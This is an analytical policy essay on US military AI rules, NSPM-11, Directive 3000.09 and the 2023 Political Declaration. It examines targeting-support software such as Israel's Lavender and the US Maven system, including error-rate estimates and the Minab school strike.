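President Trump's order to update the directive is part of a wider White House memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which turns much of the Pentagon's position in the dispute into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The rule on modifications could help testers, because a supplier could not secretly replace the version they had tested.

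NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but none of its definitions includes a number. It defines *reliability* as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than the 2020 "reliable" principle, which requires testing only within defined uses. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could mean stopping an attack, or only fixing the software afterwards.

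The memorandum does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for the updated directive to respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's policies, one of which is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for White House review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

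NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), that memorandum gave priority to AI safety, security and talent. The rescission did not cancel Directive 3000.09, which is a separate order.

The defense secretary had until 3 September 2026, 90 days from 5 June, to issue the update, and must review the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the rules current with the technology, but they also give each administration regular opportunities to loosen them.

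In his letter of 12 June, Gallego worried that a rushed update would shorten testing and speed up fielding. He warned of attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in allied countries. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He asked what safeguards would prevent this, and whether the department had assigned staff to limit civilian harm. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. Commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own troops. That incentive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians, which is a reason for testing rules that do not depend on it.

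No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a *Washington Post* investigation which found that American and Russian diplomats had pushed in September to delete several safeguards from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons. One of these would have required the weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. This suggests that the administration is reluctant to accept even general wording on reliability in an international text, though it does not show what the new directive will contain.

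The department may have finished revising the 2023 directive without releasing the new version. It is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The 2023 directive sets the testing rules for the command's weapons until a new text replaces it.

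## Software that recommends targets: the 2023 declaration, Lavender and Maven

Directive 3000.09 regulates weapons, but much of the AI that armed forces now use in targeting is not part of a weapon. Targeting support software finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide whether to attack. It may search satellite images for vehicles, score people by how closely they resemble known fighters, or match a target with an available bomb.

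### Why the senior review misses it

Suppose a program proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it and a ship's crew launches a cruise missile at the building's coordinates. The missile does not need the senior review, because a person chose the target. The program does not need it either, because the 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive does not specify how long the officer must study the building or what the officer must know before approval counts as selecting a target.

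Other rules do apply to the program. The department's 2020 AI principles cover any system that uses AI. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also covers the program, because its definition of AI includes "generating recommendations" and tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm". But none of these rules requires senior officials to approve the program before anyone uses it.

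CSIS argues that the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets to drones and decides when they strike would be selecting and engaging targets, even though only the drones carry explosives. A review of the drones alone would miss the software that makes the decision. CSIS therefore wants the definition to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

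That change would prepare the directive for fully automated chains, but it would not clearly cover software that only recommends targets. If an officer approves each target, the software meets neither the present definition nor the proposed one. CSIS also describes the scope more broadly, as any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This would include recommendation software, but perhaps also translation and mapping tools, which would be too many systems for a few top officials to review. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. That distinction is hard to apply when officers approve nearly everything the software suggests.

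The House draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027 lists functions instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would extend the directive to AI used for operational planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching weapons to targets) and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

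The Senate committee's draft would also cover AI used in targeting, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The draft would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with a required level of human judgment, and provide for training personnel to question and override the software's output.

### What the declaration asks of states

The State Department launched the declaration at The Hague on 16 February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Four of its ten measures matter most for targeting support software:

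- Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", which need not be weapons.
- People who use AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits, make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of *automation bias*, which is undue trust in a machine's output.
- AI should have well-defined uses, and rigorous testing should continue throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, states should check that its critical safety features still work.
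- States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The February version called on states to ensure that personnel exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive, and to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November text omits both provisions and calls only for "appropriate care" in developing and using AI. It addresses judgment mainly in the measure on training, which a state could follow without giving its trained officers time to apply what they learned.

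By mid-November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Vergun in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. A year later, 58 had. Israel, Ukraine, China and Russia were not on the first list, from November 2023, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. That list does not show whether Israel joined later.

The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the US endorsement of the 2023 declaration, but its other actions suggest little enthusiasm for the commitments. NSPM-11 calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment, and in September 2026 American diplomats reportedly tried to delete wording on reliability from a United Nations text on autonomous weapons.

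### Lavender

The best-known allegations about targeting support software concern Israel. On 3 April 2024, the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of a system of that name. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They described software that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as communication patterns, and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People with high enough ratings became potential targets.

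At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct for about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

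Such a check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone, two errors the sources described as typical. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 names comes to about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly five weeks for thirty analysts working forty hours a week. That would have slowed the bombing, but a large intelligence service could have done it.

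Some of the officers defended the method. One trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another thought junior militants were not worth an intelligence officer's time. The first argument has some force, because grief and exhaustion do impair judgment. But it is as much a reason to have software check people's decisions as to let people skip reviewing the software's recommendations.

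If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

people who should not have been on it. The sample supports only a rough version of this figure. Suppose staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%, which means between about 2,400 and 5,000 people.

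A larger sample would narrow this range, but it would not fix two other problems. First, the army changed the threshold. According to one officer, it accepted lower ratings on days without enough targets, and Lavender then began to mark police and civil defense workers. A sample taken at a high threshold does not measure errors at a lower one. If 20,000 names had an error rate of 10% and 17,000 added later had a rate of 25%, the list would contain 6,250 errors.

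The other problem is that the checkers counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data.

These figures are not death counts, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. They also leave out relatives and neighbors who died in attacks on correctly identified militants. Two sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

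### The Israeli denial and the American response

In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied using AI that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and officers had to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

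The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military described its rules and the officers described what people did. The military could have required an independent check that many people neglected. The denial that any such software exists is harder to accept. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. The commander stressed that people made the final decisions. Still, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observed, outsiders cannot verify the figures for Lavender without access to Israel's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) separately found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

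On 4 April 2024 the White House national security spokesman, John Kirby, told CNN that the United States was looking into the article and had not verified its content, according to Al Arabiya's *US looking into report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*. The next day a reporter asked him whether Washington would seek an investigation. "We're still looking at that", he answered, according to the White House transcript. The United States does not appear to have published any findings since.

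Neither the US directive nor the declaration binds Israel, so Washington had little to enforce. The army also reportedly approved Lavender for general use before the declaration's November text existed. Washington could still have raised the matter as Israel's main arms supplier, but Kirby was wary of involvement in Israeli targeting. Speaking about an Israeli strike that had killed aid workers, he said there was no intention to put Americans "in the decision-making loop" on Israeli operations.

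### Maven and the war with Iran

The US military's main targeting support software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how it identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. He said in a video described by ABC17 News that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this. The same month, the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a formal program of record, as CSIS notes.

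In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Those results may not describe the present version, but they show that comparing a system with people can reveal shortfalls in its accuracy. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. The Senate committee's draft contains a similar ban but no waiver, so it does not include that test.

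Maven's speed is clearer than its accuracy. In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times what it could process before Maven. That averages one every 86 seconds, though each target may have received longer attention, since many teams can work at once and may have prepared some targets before the war. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days, a pace it called "near unprecedented in modern conflict". Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively attribute this pace to AI.

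Supporters see speed as the main benefit. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favors AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026).

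On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline overstates AI's role, because the officials Bloomberg cited blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

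*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of American press reports, gives the fullest explanation of the error. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

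Other accounts attribute the failure more directly to people. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, although Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site.

These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended a site from an old record, and an officer could have approved it, believing the software had checked the record's age. Automation bias usually means accepting a machine's wrong answer, but here some staff seem to have trusted the machine to perform a check that, according to its maker, it was not meant to do. Human approval alone would not correct such a mistake, but accurate training on what Maven does not check might. The declaration calls for such training.

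The Pentagon opened an investigation in March 2026. It also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN story relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigation's findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. As of late September, Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Explanations of its cause therefore still depend on unnamed officials and on a company with an interest in the outcome.

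### The September hearing

At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September 2026, witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two other institutions warned members of the House that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has similarly argued that there is little reason to think people who double-check generative AI's work in military intelligence can catch every mistake (AI Now Institute, *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*).

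The protection that human approval provides depends on the share of errors officers catch. If 10% of a program's recommendations are wrong and officers catch half of those errors, they still approve wrong recommendations amounting to 5% of the original total. If they catch only one error in ten, the figure is 9%. The military could measure the share caught by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many officers reject at wartime speed. No such measurement for Maven appears to be public. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests of how people and AI systems work together in realistic settings with civilians present, which could provide one.
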